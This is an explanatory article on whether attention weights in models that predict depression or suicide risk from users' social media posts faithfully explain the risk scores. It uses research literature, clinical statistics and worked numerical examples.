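# Attention weights over a user's posts as an explanation of a risk model's predictions

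## How a risk model weighs a user's posts

Since the early 2010s, computer scientists have trained models to estimate from people's social media posts whether they have, or may be developing, a mental health condition. Such a model takes one user's posts and outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. The condition is often depression, while other models are trained to detect signs of anorexia, self-harm, problem gambling or suicide risk.

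A user may have hundreds of posts, most of them on non-medical topics. Many of the models therefore contain an attention mechanism, which sets each post's share, or attention weight, when the model averages over all the user's posts. The weights for one user sum to 1. The model produces them with every prediction, without extra computation, and researchers commonly present the posts with the highest weights as the reason for the score. Whether the weights explain the score depends first on what they do inside the model.

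### From posts to a risk score

Amini and Kosseim (2025), in *From Posts to Predictions*, use one of the simplest versions of the design. Their input is a user's Reddit posts in chronological order. They join the title and body of each post and keep the first 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). An encoder then turns each post $i$ separately into a vector $e_i$, a list of 768 numbers that represents the post's content. The encoder is DisorBERT, a version of the language model BERT that other researchers had adapted to social media language and mental health.

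A scoring layer reduces each vector to a single number, the logit:

$$\ell_i = F_2(\tanh(F_1(e_i)))$$

Here $F_1$ takes the 768 numbers to 384, the function tanh squeezes each of those into the range from −1 to 1, and $F_2$ combines them into one. A logit means little by itself. The softmax function converts the logits of all $n$ posts into attention weights:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(\ell_j)}$$

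The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. The weights depend only on differences between logits, so a post whose logit is 0.69 higher than another's gets twice the weight. A post's weight also depends on the user's other posts. When the user publishes a new post, the denominator grows and every earlier post loses some weight, even though its text has not changed. If the weight is split evenly, each of 16 posts gets 0.0625, and each of 362 posts gets less than 0.003.

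The model then uses the weights to average the post vectors into one vector for the user, and the final layer turns that vector into the risk score:

$$u = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i e_i, \qquad z = v \cdot u + b, \qquad \text{risk score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training sets the vector $v$ and the constant $b$. The total $z$ can be any real number, and the last formula (the sigmoid function) maps it to a risk score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5.

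Because this final layer is linear, the total splits up by post. Leaving the constant aside,

$$z = v \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i e_i = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \,(v \cdot e_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i$$

The post score, $s_i = v \cdot e_i$, is what the final layer would output, before conversion to a probability, if its only input were that post's vector. A post's contribution to the total is its attention weight times its post score.

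The training data has one label per user, at risk or not, and doesn't mark which posts matter. The training algorithm adjusts all the parameters together, including those of the scoring layer, to bring the risk scores closer to the labels. If posts of some kind end up with high weights, it is because weighting them heavily helped separate at-risk users from the others in the training data.

Other models select which posts can enter the average. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression*, compare every post with a set of template sentences. Most of the templates come from the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire covering 21 symptoms, and three are plain statements of depression, diagnosis or treatment. Only the 16 posts closest to any template go on to the attention stage, and the rest get no weight.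 With the screened posts, the network reached an F1 of 70.3 on its test users, compared with 43.2 when it used each user's latest posts instead. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues also add a contextual encoder, which mixes information from the user's other posts into each post's vector before the attention step. Each weight therefore applies to a vector that partly reflects other posts. Han, Mao and Cambria (2022), in *Hierarchical Attention Network for Explainable Depression Detection on Twitter*, deliberately omitted this mixing so that each vector would still represent a single tweet. In some newer models, such as the one in *Protective Factor-Aware Dynamic Influence Learning for Suicide Risk Prediction on Social Media* (2025), the timing of posts also affects the weights.

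### Where the labels come from

Most labels are based on what users have written about themselves. A major public source is eRisk, a yearly series of shared tasks (contests in which research teams run their systems on the same data) at the European evaluation forum CLEF. It began with depression in 2017 and added anorexia in 2018, self-harm in 2019 and pathological gambling in 2021 (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*). In the early-detection tasks, a system receives a user's writings bit by bit, oldest first. It may raise an alert at any point but cannot withdraw it.

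The depression data follow a method that Losada and Crestani described in 2016 in *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use*. They searched Reddit for explicit statements of a diagnosis and checked the matches by hand. They did not count users as depressed if they only said they were depressed or suspected it. The controls were random users, plus some who were active in the depression forum but did not have the condition, often because a close relative had it. The collection had 137 depressed users, with an average of 362 posts and comments each, and 755 controls, with an average of 638. Losada and Crestani deleted the post that announced each diagnosis so that a classifier could not rely on the phrases they had searched for. They acknowledged that some labels must be wrong, because a user may claim a diagnosis falsely and a control may be depressed, but they expected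 the effect to be negligible.

The label describes a person and covers the whole posting history. Some users had received their diagnosis the day before they mentioned it and others years earlier, so the posts may date from before the diagnosis, from long after it, or from both. The collection does not mark which posts express symptoms, so researchers can use it to check a model's prediction about a user, but not whether the model's attention weights favored the right posts.

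Other datasets select users and posts differently, which changes what a model's attention can weigh. Georgetown University's *Reddit Self-reported Depression Diagnosis (RSDD) dataset* covers about 9,000 users who reported a diagnosis and 107,000 matched controls. It excludes every post in a mental health forum and every post with a depression keyword, so only indirect signs remain. In the Twitter data that Han and colleagues used, by contrast, a user counts as not depressed only if none of the user's tweets ever contained the string "depress". When Han and colleagues removed diagnosis statements and words such as "depress" and "anxiety" from the tweets, their model's average F1 on validation users fell from 0.973 to 0.928 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Some of the model's performance, though clearly not most of it, depended on vocabulary close to the rule that had produced the labels.

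Some datasets also label single posts. *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (2026) describes the 2026 IEEE BigData Cup, in which systems assign Reddit posts to one of four levels of suicide risk and extract the phrases that support each judgement. *ReDSM5* (Bao, Pérez and Parapar, 2025) provides a Reddit dataset for the depression symptoms in DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, with benchmarks for recognising symptoms and generating explanations. The eRisk series is moving in a similar direction. Its 2025 depression task supplied whole discussion threads instead of isolated posts, and *eRisk 2026* (2026) announces tasks on conversation, context and symptom retrieval. Post-level annotations record what a human reader finds telling in a post, but a model trained on user labels may have relied on something else.

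### How the weights came to serve as explanations

The idea that attention explains a classification is older than its use in mental health. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, built a network with two tiers. The lower tier averages the vectors of the words in a sentence, with an attention weight for each word, and the upper tier averages the sentence vectors into one vector for the document. At each tier the network compares every item with a learned context vector $q$, which Yang and colleagues liken to a fixed question about which items are informative. For sentence $i$ with vector $h_i$, the weight is

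$$a_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(q \cdot \tanh(W h_i + c)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(q \cdot \tanh(W h_j + c)\big)}$$

where $W$ and $c$ are further learned parameters. This is the scoring layer of Amini and Kosseim in other letters, with $q$ in the place of $F_2$. The vector $h_i$ comes from a contextual encoder, so it also summarises the neighbouring sentences.

Yang and colleagues wrote that attention often improves performance and also "provides insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision". They illustrated the second benefit with restaurant reviews. The weight of the word "good" tended to be low in reviews with the worst rating and rose with the rating, while "bad" showed the opposite pattern. In sample documents, words such as "delicious" and "terrible" had heavy weights. The gain in accuracy was modest. On the 2013 Yelp reviews, the network got 68.2 percent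 of the ratings right, against 67.0 percent for a version that weighted all words and sentences equally, so most of the accuracy was available without informative weights.

Mental health researchers then replaced sentences with posts and the document with a user. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Latent Suicide Risk Detection on Microblog via Suicide-Oriented Word Embeddings*, applied two layers of attention to posts on the Chinese platform Weibo and treated a post's weight as its suicide risk. For each of four selected users, the monthly sum of the weights correlated at above 0.6 with the number of suicide-related words the user had left in a separate comment thread, where they wrote more openly. Cao and colleagues took this as proof that attention can reveal a person's inner emotional world. Four selected users are weak evidence for that, and a month with many posts will tend to have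 a higher sum almost regardless of what the posts contain.

In *Explainable Depression Detection with Multi-Aspect Features Using a Hybrid Deep Learning Model*, Zogan, Razzak and colleagues later made a bolder claim, that highly weighted tweets "likely explain why a user is depressed". Presumably they meant that the tweets explain why the model classified the user as depressed. The literal claim is about the causes of someone's illness, and no weight in a classifier could support it.

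Han and colleagues make the strongest claim for the weights, which they say "quantitatively describe how much each tweet" contributes to the predicted label. They say the same of the weights on metaphors, which their model takes as a second input. To demonstrate this, they show the top five tweets and metaphors for each of two depressed users. One user's tweets mixed complaints with self-reassurance, which they interpret as self-soothing. The other's were mostly tragic news items, which they interpret as a habit of quoting such news. Both interpretations are possible, but it is hard to say which list of tweets would have counted against their claim about the weights.

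Zhang and colleagues were more careful and compared the weights with a baseline, the even share of 0.0625 that each of one user's 16 posts would get. They printed four of the posts. Two with strong signs of depression had weights well above the baseline, one of them 0.202, and two without such signs had weights below it. They wrote that this suggests the "usefulness of the attention weight as an explanation". The weights in this example matched what a reader would look for, but the example does not show how much the prediction depended on those posts.

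### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a human reader, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Either can occur without the other. Suppose many depressed users in a model's training data happened to play the same video game, and the model came to rely on posts about it. An explanation that highlighted those posts would be faithful, but a clinician would find it absurd. If the explanation instead highlighted a sad post that the model had barely used, it would be plausible but unfaithful.

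Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to the model's reasoning may be the worst case. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An implausible explanation would at least have made the judge suspicious.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights than without them, because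 the more sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct predictions, even though the highlighted words would have played no part in any prediction.

On this view, the printed examples from Yelp, Weibo and Twitter are evidence of plausibility. Attention weights differ from an explanation added afterwards because they enter the computation, and Jacovi and Goldberg note that researchers had considered attention "inherently interpretable" for this reason. They treat that label as a claim that needs the same checks as any other. They also warn against demanding perfect faithfulness. An explanation simpler than the model must lose some information, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the explanation does not match the model. They want to know how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input. Few studies of mental health models have tried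 to measure this, but Amini and Kosseim did and report a high degree of faithfulness on four eRisk tasks.

### An example with five posts

In a made-up example, a user has written five posts, labeled A to E from earliest to latest. The encoder processes each post separately, and the final layer is linear with no constant term.

| Post | Subject | Attention weight | Post score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
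| A | Poor sleep | 0.10 | +1 | +0.10 |
| B | Football | 0.05 | −2 | −0.10 |
| C | Hopelessness | 0.25 | +3 | +0.75 |
| D | A first helpful therapy session | 0.40 | −0.5 | −0.20 |
| E | Irritability | 0.20 | +2 | +0.40 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | +0.95 |

The contributions add up to 0.95, and the sigmoid function turns this into a risk score of $1/(1+e^{-0.95})$, or 0.72. With the common cut-off of 0.5, the model would flag the user as at risk.

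Post D has by far the largest attention weight. Its weight is eight times that of B because the scoring layer gave it a logit about 2.1 higher. But D's post score is negative, so it contributes −0.20 and lowers the risk score. C raises the score most, with a weight of only 0.25. A display that ranked the posts by attention weight would list D, the therapy session, as the top reason for the risk score of 0.72.

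## What a clinician would need the explanation to show

Suppose the display in the example above highlighted post C, on hopelessness, and dated it to three weeks ago. Most clinicians would take this to mean that hopelessness expressed three weeks ago had raised the risk score to 0.72. A statement that a given symptom expressed at a given time raised or lowered the score is a temporal attribution. Some developers present attention weights as a source of such statements. Lee, Son and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Suicide Prevention from Bipolar Disorder with Temporal Symptom-Aware Multitask Learning*, write that the weights in their model can help clinicians intervene in time.

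### Why a bare score is not enough

A clinician who sees a risk score of 0.72 has a reason to talk to the person but doesn't know what to ask about. One person with that score may have stopped sleeping after a change of medication, and another may have lost a job and begun to drink, so they need different questions and different help. Shelat, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?*, argue that anyone who has to respond to a flagged post needs a graded judgement of the risk, the wording that judgement is based on, and the circumstances that make the writer more or less safe.

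In 2019 the organisers of CLPsych, a series of shared tasks on language and clinical psychology, argued that a yes-or-no flag picks out more people than anyone can respond to, and that services need graded risk levels to decide who to help first. In 2024 they also asked for systems that highlight the text behind each judgement, because a reviewer who can see the reason for a flag can more easily decide what to do about it.

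### When risk rises

Suicide researchers distinguish lasting risk factors from short-term warning signs. *Age-specific profiles of suicide warning signs among Korean suicide decedents, 2013–2020* defines a risk factor as an indicator of vulnerability over time and a warning sign as an observable change in speech, behavior or emotion that may point to more immediate risk. Childhood adversity may affect risk throughout life but does not help anyone judge whether the coming week is dangerous. According to *Examining contemporaneous and temporal associations of real-time suicidal ideation using network analysis*, an abrupt change in sleep or mood might help with that judgment. The review *Suicide Prevention in Youth* similarly criticizes earlier studies of adolescents for identifying who was at greatest risk but not when.

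In practice the time window does seem to matter. Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues (2025), in *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration*, followed up 269,374 suicide risk evaluations of 153,736 patients in the US veterans' health system. At each evaluation a clinician had recorded whether each of 43 items was present. For each item, Saulnier and colleagues calculated a hazard ratio, which compares the rate of suicide after evaluations that recorded the item with the rate after those that did not. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Some of the unadjusted ratios, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

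| Item recorded | Suicide within 30 days | Suicide within 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preparations for an attempt | 4.50 (2.94–6.89) | 2.85 (2.12–3.82) |
| Suicidal ideation | 3.94 (2.19–7.09) | 2.78 (2.13–3.63) |
| Hopelessness | 1.60 (1.09–2.34) | 1.64 (1.38–1.97) |
| Sleep disturbance | 1.05 (0.70–1.56) | 1.18 (0.99–1.40) |
| Prior suicide attempt | 0.88 (0.51–1.51) | 1.42 (1.16–1.74) |

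A prior attempt, one of the best-known risk factors, was associated with a higher rate of suicide over the year but not over the first month. For direct preparations, the ratio was highest in the first month. This contrast is uncertain because only 144 of the evaluations preceded a suicide within 30 days, so the intervals for that window are wide, and the two intervals for direct preparations overlap. Hopelessness and sleep disturbance are both on the evaluation form's list of warning signs, but the ratio for hopelessness was about the same in both windows, and sleep disturbance had no clear relation to suicide in either.

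Ballard, Farmer and colleagues (2020), in *Symptom trajectories in the months before and after a suicide attempt*, used data from a study of 4,360 patients with bipolar disorder, 245 of whom attempted suicide during the study. They compared ratings of suicidal ideation for 216 people in the 120 days on either side of their attempt with ratings for 648 matched patients who made no attempt. Ideation worsened over the 120 days before the attempt, then improved, and reached the comparison group's level by 90 days afterwards. Depressed mood, loss of interest, guilt and self-esteem followed a similar pattern. Anxiety, agitation and irritability changed less and for a shorter time.

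This is good evidence that a clinician should interpret a post about guilt from last month differently from one written two years ago, and that the relevant window may differ between symptoms. If a model had learned such patterns, a temporal attribution could show the clinician which recent change had raised the score, helping them choose what to ask about and what to treat. But Ballard and colleagues started from attempts and examined the months around them, so their results do not show how often symptoms worsen in the same way without an attempt. They also had only 395 ratings from before an attempt, fewer than two per person, and it is unclear how many individuals followed the group pattern.

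### How well anyone can predict

A temporal attribution is less useful if the risk score it explains predicts outcomes poorly. The meta-analysis *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017) covered 365 studies from 50 years, with 3,428 estimates of how well a risk factor predicted a later outcome. It found that prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome, that no category of risk factor did far better than chance, and that accuracy had not improved over the 50 years.

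These findings are strong evidence against any claim that a single symptom identifies the people in danger. They are less relevant to warning signs, because few of the studies were designed to detect them. *Improving the prospective prediction of a near-term suicide attempt in veterans* points out that the average study lasted nearly ten years and only 5 percent had a follow-up of six months or less. The studies also rarely tested factors in combination, as a risk model does, and the meta-analysis recommended a move to machine learning.

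Machine learning has not solved the problem so far. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies of models that predicted suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records. The area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, was between 0.69 and 0.93. But only 6 to 17 percent of the people whom the models classed as high risk went on to have the outcome. The main reason is that the outcomes are rare. By Bayes' rule,

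$$\text{odds after a high-risk result} = \text{odds before} \times LR$$

where $LR$, the positive likelihood ratio, is how many times more common a high-risk result is among people who go on to the outcome than among everyone else. The pooled ratios were between 6.5 and 9.9. Take a ratio of 10 and people who have just left hospital after treatment for self-harm, about 2 percent of whom die by suicide within a year. Their odds rise from 0.02/0.98 to about 0.20, which is a probability of 17 percent. In the general population, where the yearly figure is about 0.01 percent, the same result means a probability of 0.1 percent. A model that scanned all the users of a social media platform would presumably be closer to the second case.

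Spittal and colleagues concluded that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. For people treated in hospital for self-harm, they recommended assessing every patient's needs, treating the risk factors that can be changed, and providing aftercare of proven benefit.

In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) argue that criticism of suicide prediction relies too much on measures of this kind. They think models should estimate a probability instead of sorting people into high and low risk, and that the right threshold for action depends on the clinical context. This seems right, since a probability of 5 percent might justify a phone call but not a hospital admission. But it helps less with the social media models, whose scores may not be probabilities in the required sense. In the eRisk depression collection,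 for instance, the share of depressed users depends on how Losada and Crestani assembled the collection, so a model trained on it learns nothing about how common depression is among the people it will later score.

It is unclear whether weak prediction makes explanations more or less useful. Clinicians have less reason to care how a model reached a score that means little. But assessing needs depends on finding treatable problems, and a display that led a clinician to recent posts about sleep or guilt could help with that even if the score were poor. A search tool for symptoms could do the same without a risk model. Attention weights are supposed to add an explanation of why a person's score is high, which they do only if the highlighted posts affected the score.

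### What clinicians ask for, and whether it helps them

For *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice* (2022), Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues held ten focus groups with 40 clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital. The clinicians tried a prototype that displayed a fictional patient's suicide risk score, the top risk factors behind it, and the estimated risk of an attempt in the next 90 days. The score came from a model that uses health records, not social media.

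Participants in all ten groups wanted to see which features had contributed to a patient's score. In nine groups they wanted to see how scores changed over time, and in six they wanted the tool to separate chronic predictors from those that vary. With these requests together, participants came close to asking for temporal attributions. Most respondents to an online survey of mental health clinicians, *Machine Learning Algorithms in Suicide Prevention* (2020), also preferred to know which features had contributed to a flag, although only 68 of the 139 participants gave complete data.

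A clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, said they would open an explanation if the tool's rating differed from their own, and probably not otherwise. If that is typical, clinicians will mostly read explanations when deciding whether to change their minds, so a convincing but unfaithful one could do real damage. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for a related problem, in which persuasive explanations lead people to trust a system even when its advice is wrong.

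Results from medical imaging are mixed on whether explanations improve decisions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own and 87.7 percent with an AI prediction. Their accuracy was 88.5 percent when they also saw a map of the image regions behind the prediction, but that last gain was not statistically significant.

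In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations did help. The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists (the average of their accuracy on diseased cases and their accuracy on healthy ones) rose from 79.9 percent with the AI's predictions alone to 82.7 percent with explanations added. But 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations, while 34 did better. Neither experiment involved text or suicide risk, so they are only a rough guide to whether highlighted posts would help a psychiatrist.

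### Five claims in one highlighted post

A clinician who takes the highlight on post C as a reason for concern accepts at least five claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The post received a large weight | The weight, compared with an even share |
| The post changed the score | The model's output when the post is absent or different |
| The symptom in the post is what changed the score | The output when only the wording about the symptom changes, and a sound judgement that the post expresses that symptom |
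| The timing mattered | The output when the post's date or position changes but its text does not |
| The symptom raises this person's real risk | Studies of what later happened to similar people, and knowledge of this person |

The weight is the easy part to show because the model outputs it, though a clinician also needs a baseline to interpret it. Post C's weight of 0.25 is only slightly above the even share of 0.20 for a user with five posts, but it would be about 90 times the even share for a user with 362.

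A large attention weight does not show whether a post changed the score, or in which direction. In the example, post D had the largest weight and lowered the score. To find out what a post did, someone has to choose a changed version of the input and compare the model's output on it with the original output. The choice matters because deleting the post may give a different answer from replacing it with a neutral one.

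Even if a post changed the score, the symptom it mentions may not be the reason. In the invented post "Barely slept again, but at least the late match was good," the model might have responded to the lost sleep or to the match. A researcher could edit the post to say the user slept well and see whether the score falls, then restore the original and change only the match. If changing the match has the larger effect, "poor sleep raised the score" is the wrong description, even if it looks reasonable next to the highlighted post.

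Showing whether timing mattered needs a similar experiment, which changes the post's date but keeps its words the same. If the score does not change when the post moves from last month to two years ago, the date shown to the clinician had no part in the prediction. Some models receive no dates, so the date cannot have affected their predictions, whatever the attention weights are.

Showing that a symptom raises a person's real risk takes evidence about people, not experiments on the model, and that evidence is often inconsistent. Saulnier and colleagues found that anxiety was associated with a higher rate of suicide within 30 days (hazard ratio 1.80), after adjusting for the other items, diagnoses and demographic factors. *Symptoms of mania and anxiety do not contribute to suicidal ideation* found no increase in suicidal ideation or behavior attributable to anxiety in 626 people with bipolar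 disorder who were at least moderately depressed. The two studies differ in their patients and outcomes, so both may be right, but a clinician would still have to decide which study's patients their own patient resembles.

In the same adjusted analysis, the ratio for anger was 0.50, although the evaluation form lists anger as a warning sign. Concluding that anger protects people would be rash. Bentley and colleagues warn of a similar mistake with risk models. Clinicians who see a feature on the display may assume that treating it will lower the patient's risk, but a predictive model does not show this.

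Absolute risk can also be low when a strong predictor is present. Direct preparations had the highest 30-day ratio in the table above, but only about 0.2 percent of the evaluations that recorded them were followed by a suicide within 30 days, compared with 0.05 percent of all evaluations. A clinician should take such preparations very seriously, but a model that predicted suicide within a month and gave them a large weight would still be wrong about most of the people it flagged for that reason.

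### Agreement with human readers

Attention weights most need to support the claim that the post changed the score, and researchers often judge that claim by asking whether people would have picked the same text. The 2026 IEEE BigData Cup scores entries partly on this kind of agreement. Trained annotators labeled 1,635 posts by 153 users of a Reddit forum about suicide, using definitions based on a standard clinical scale. For each post they chose a risk level, marked any phrases that supported it, and noted which of 24 risk and protective factors were present. According to *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA*, agreement with the annotators on the risk level counts for 40 percent of an entry's score, and agreement on the phrases and on the factors counts for 30 percent each.

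This scoring does not measure whether a system used the phrases to reach its risk level. A team could keep all its risk predictions, replace its phrases with another team's, and get a different score for explanation. The actual entries come close to this. In the QLoRA entry, separately trained models produced the final phrases and the final risk levels. Shelat and colleagues, who came third of 53 teams with a phrase score of 0.7953, fed the predicted risk level into the models that mark the phrases, so the evidence came after the judgement it was meant to support. Both choices are within the rules, and the phrases may well help a reviewer read a post faster, but they do not show how the system reached the risk level.

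The human annotations are also a less firm standard than a reader might infer from the decimal scores. Shelat and colleagues note that the annotators' codebook defines each of the 24 factors but not which words count as evidence, so the reference is one annotator's judgement about one post. For 588 of the posts, or 36 percent, the annotators marked no phrase. A system still has to base its risk level for those posts on something in the text, so a faithful explanation would point to that text and disagree with the annotators.

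Mohammadi, Raff and colleagues (2024), in *WellDunn*, compared attention weights directly with expert explanations. Each of the 3,092 Reddit posts in their dataset was labeled with the main aspect of wellness it concerned, such as physical or social, and with the text that justified the label. They trained several language models to predict the label, took the four tokens in each post with the most attention, and counted how often these overlapped by at least half with the experts' text. The highest figure for any model was 0.28. RoBERTa scored 0.00, even though its predictions were among the best, correlating at 0.80 with the true labels.

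Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that the models may be "right for the wrong reasons", relying on accidental patterns in the training data. That may be true, but low overlap between the words with the most attention and the words the experts marked is weak evidence for it. A model could use the experts' words well and still put its heaviest attention on punctuation, because information about a word can reach the output by other routes.

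The overlap measure is also hard to interpret. The posts average 112 words and the experts' explanations about 25, so four tokens could never cover half of a typical explanation. Perhaps the rule was that at least two of the four tokens had to fall inside it. In that case, four words picked at random from an average post would pass a little over 20 percent of the time:

$$1 - (1-p)^4 - 4p(1-p)^3 \approx 0.22, \qquad p = \tfrac{25}{112}$$

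On that reading, even the best model did only slightly better than random picking, and models with ordinary training did worse than random on average, at 0.14. The weights in this study clearly did not match what experts would mark. The study does not show which words the models used.

High overlap would not have shown that the highlighted posts contributed to the prediction either. If post C kept its weight of 0.25 but had a post score of 0, an expert would approve of the highlighted post on hopelessness even though it added nothing to the total.

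People's trust in an explanation is even further removed from its faithfulness. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, asked whether faithful highlights help people understand a model. They chose a classifier of bird photographs because earlier studies had found that highlighted regions in such tasks match the features that affect the model's predictions. They divided 180 people from a university psychology pool into nine groups. Eight groups each saw a different kind of explanation, and the ninth saw none. Participants then judged which images the classifier would get right.

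The groups that had seen highlighted regions did not do significantly better than the group with no explanation. The group that had learned which concepts, such as stripes, mattered to the classifier did significantly better, as did the group that had seen what change to an image would have changed the classifier's answer.

The title claims more than the experiment supports. None of the five highlighting methods displayed a model's own attention weights, and Akula and Zhu relied on earlier work for the highlights' faithfulness without measuring it on their classifier. Still, if the highlights were faithful, people saw accurate information about what the model had used and could not predict its behavior any better. A psychiatrist who finds highlighted posts convincing may also be no better at predicting the risk model's behavior, and does not know whether the highlights are faithful.

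## What the model's design settles before any test

If a model's final layer is linear and its encoder processes each post separately, the attention weights and post scores are enough to calculate how much each post added to the risk score and what the score would have been without it. This calculation does not work in other designs. A model's published description usually has enough detail to show which case applies.

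### Contributions in the simplest design

Amini and Kosseim's model encodes each post separately and has a linear final layer, so its total is the sum of the posts' contributions plus a constant. *Understanding Attention for Text Classification* (Sun and Lu, 2020) derives the same sum for the words of a document. In Sun and Lu's account, a word's score measures its association with one class or the other, while its attention weight measures its relative importance within the document. Amini and Kosseim judge how informative a post is by its weight alone, although calculating its score too would take very little extra work.

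The contributions are exact for the total but not for the risk score, because the sigmoid flattens out at both ends. If a user's total falls by 0.68 from 0.95, the risk score drops from 0.72 to 0.57, but the same fall from a total of 4 only lowers the risk score from 0.98 to 0.97. Each contribution is also for a whole post, so it does not show which words gave the post its score.

A post's contribution is how much it changes the score compared with a post that has the same weight but a post score of 0. A clinician is more likely to wonder what the score would have been if the user had never written the post, which requires a different calculation.

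### Removing one post

Let $w$ be the post's attention weight, $s$ its post score and $L$ the user's total. When the post disappears, the logits of the other posts stay the same, so their weights keep the same ratios to each other. They have to sum to 1 again, so each grows by a factor of $1/(1-w)$. The other posts' contributions used to sum to $L - ws$, and the new total is that sum multiplied by the same factor. The leave-one-out effect, meaning the old total minus the new one, is

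$$L - \frac{L - ws}{1-w} = \frac{w\,(s-L)}{1-w}$$

The final layer's constant is the same before and after, so it cancels out. For the five invented posts, whose total is 0.95, the formula gives:

| Post | Attention weight | Contribution | Leave-one-out effect | Total without the post | Risk score without the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (poor sleep) | 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.01 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
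| B (football) | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.16 | 1.11 | 0.75 |
| C (hopelessness) | 0.25 | +0.75 | +0.68 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| D (therapy session) | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.97 | 1.92 | 0.87 |
| E (irritability) | 0.20 | +0.40 | +0.26 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Removing D doubles the total, although its contribution was only −0.20. D held 40 percent of the weight, and without it that weight goes to the other four posts, most of which point towards risk. Removing A changes almost nothing, because its post score of +1 is close to the total.

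Removing a post lowers the user's total if the post's score is above that total and raises it if the score is below, even when the score is positive. For example, if A had a post score of +0.5, it would contribute +0.05 to a total of 0.90, but removing it would raise the total to 0.94.

An attention weight gives neither the direction nor the size of a post's effect. Post A has twice the weight of post B but less than a twentieth of its effect, so a large weight is not enough to tell whether a post mattered. In this design, though, a small weight limits a post's effect. If a post has a weight of 0.003 and its post score is 10 points above the total, removing it lowers the total by only 0.03. A tiny weight is therefore good evidence that a single post hardly mattered, unless post scores in that model can be extreme.

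The effects of removing posts separately also do not sum to the effect of removing them together. Without C the user's risk score is 0.57, and without E it is 0.67, so the model would still flag the user in either case. Without both posts the total is −0.36 and the risk score is 0.41, so the model would no longer flag the user. If a user writes twenty nearly identical posts about hopelessness, removing any one of them may barely change the score, even if the twenty together produce it.

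### Why evidence against risk can get a high weight

It may seem odd that a risk model would give its largest weight to a post that lowers the risk score. The way these models learn makes it unsurprising. If training raises a post's logit $\ell$ slightly, the total changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell} = w\,(s-L)$$

which is the leave-one-out effect without the division by $1-w$. The same factor appears in Sun and Lu's equations for how attention develops during training. For a user whose label is "at risk", training pushes the total up, so it favors higher logits for posts that score above the total. For a user with the other label, it favors higher logits for posts that score below the total. Content typical of either group can therefore gain weight at the expense of neutral content. A post about a helpful therapy session might get a high weight because such posts help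 the model recognise people who are not at risk.

Sun and Lu conclude that words strongly associated with either class will tend to get more attention than neutral words. They assume balanced data, inputs without context and a suitable value for a scaling factor in the attention formula. If the factor is badly chosen, words associated with one class may get high attention and those associated with the other low attention. Mental health data are rarely balanced. Amini and Kosseim's training data for depression had 214 at-risk users and 1,493 others, so Sun and Lu's analysis is only a rough guide to what Amini and Kosseim's model learned.

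*Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) distinguishes between which items matter and which class each item supports. Softmax weights are always positive, so at best they measure an item's general importance and cannot show which class it supports.

### A non-linear final layer

A linear final layer cannot respond to combinations of symptoms, so some developers put a small neural network after the average instead. The model's score is then no longer a sum of separate contributions from each post.

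Suppose the averaged vector has two entries, $x$ for lost sleep and $y$ for hopelessness, and the final network outputs $\max(0,\ x + y - 0.3)$. One post about sleep has $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, and one about hopelessness has $x = 0$ and $y = 1$. Each has a weight of 0.2, and both entries are 0 in all the user's other posts. The output is $\max(0,\ 0.2 + 0.2 - 0.3)$, or 0.1. Without the sleep post, the weight of the hopelessness post rises to 0.25, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so the output is 0. Removing the hopelessness post instead has the same result.

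Each post on its own accounts for the entire output of 0.1, so any division of it between them is a matter of convention. The post scores do not help divide it, because the network would output 0.7 for either post alone, and weight times post score would sum to 0.28, nearly three times the real output.

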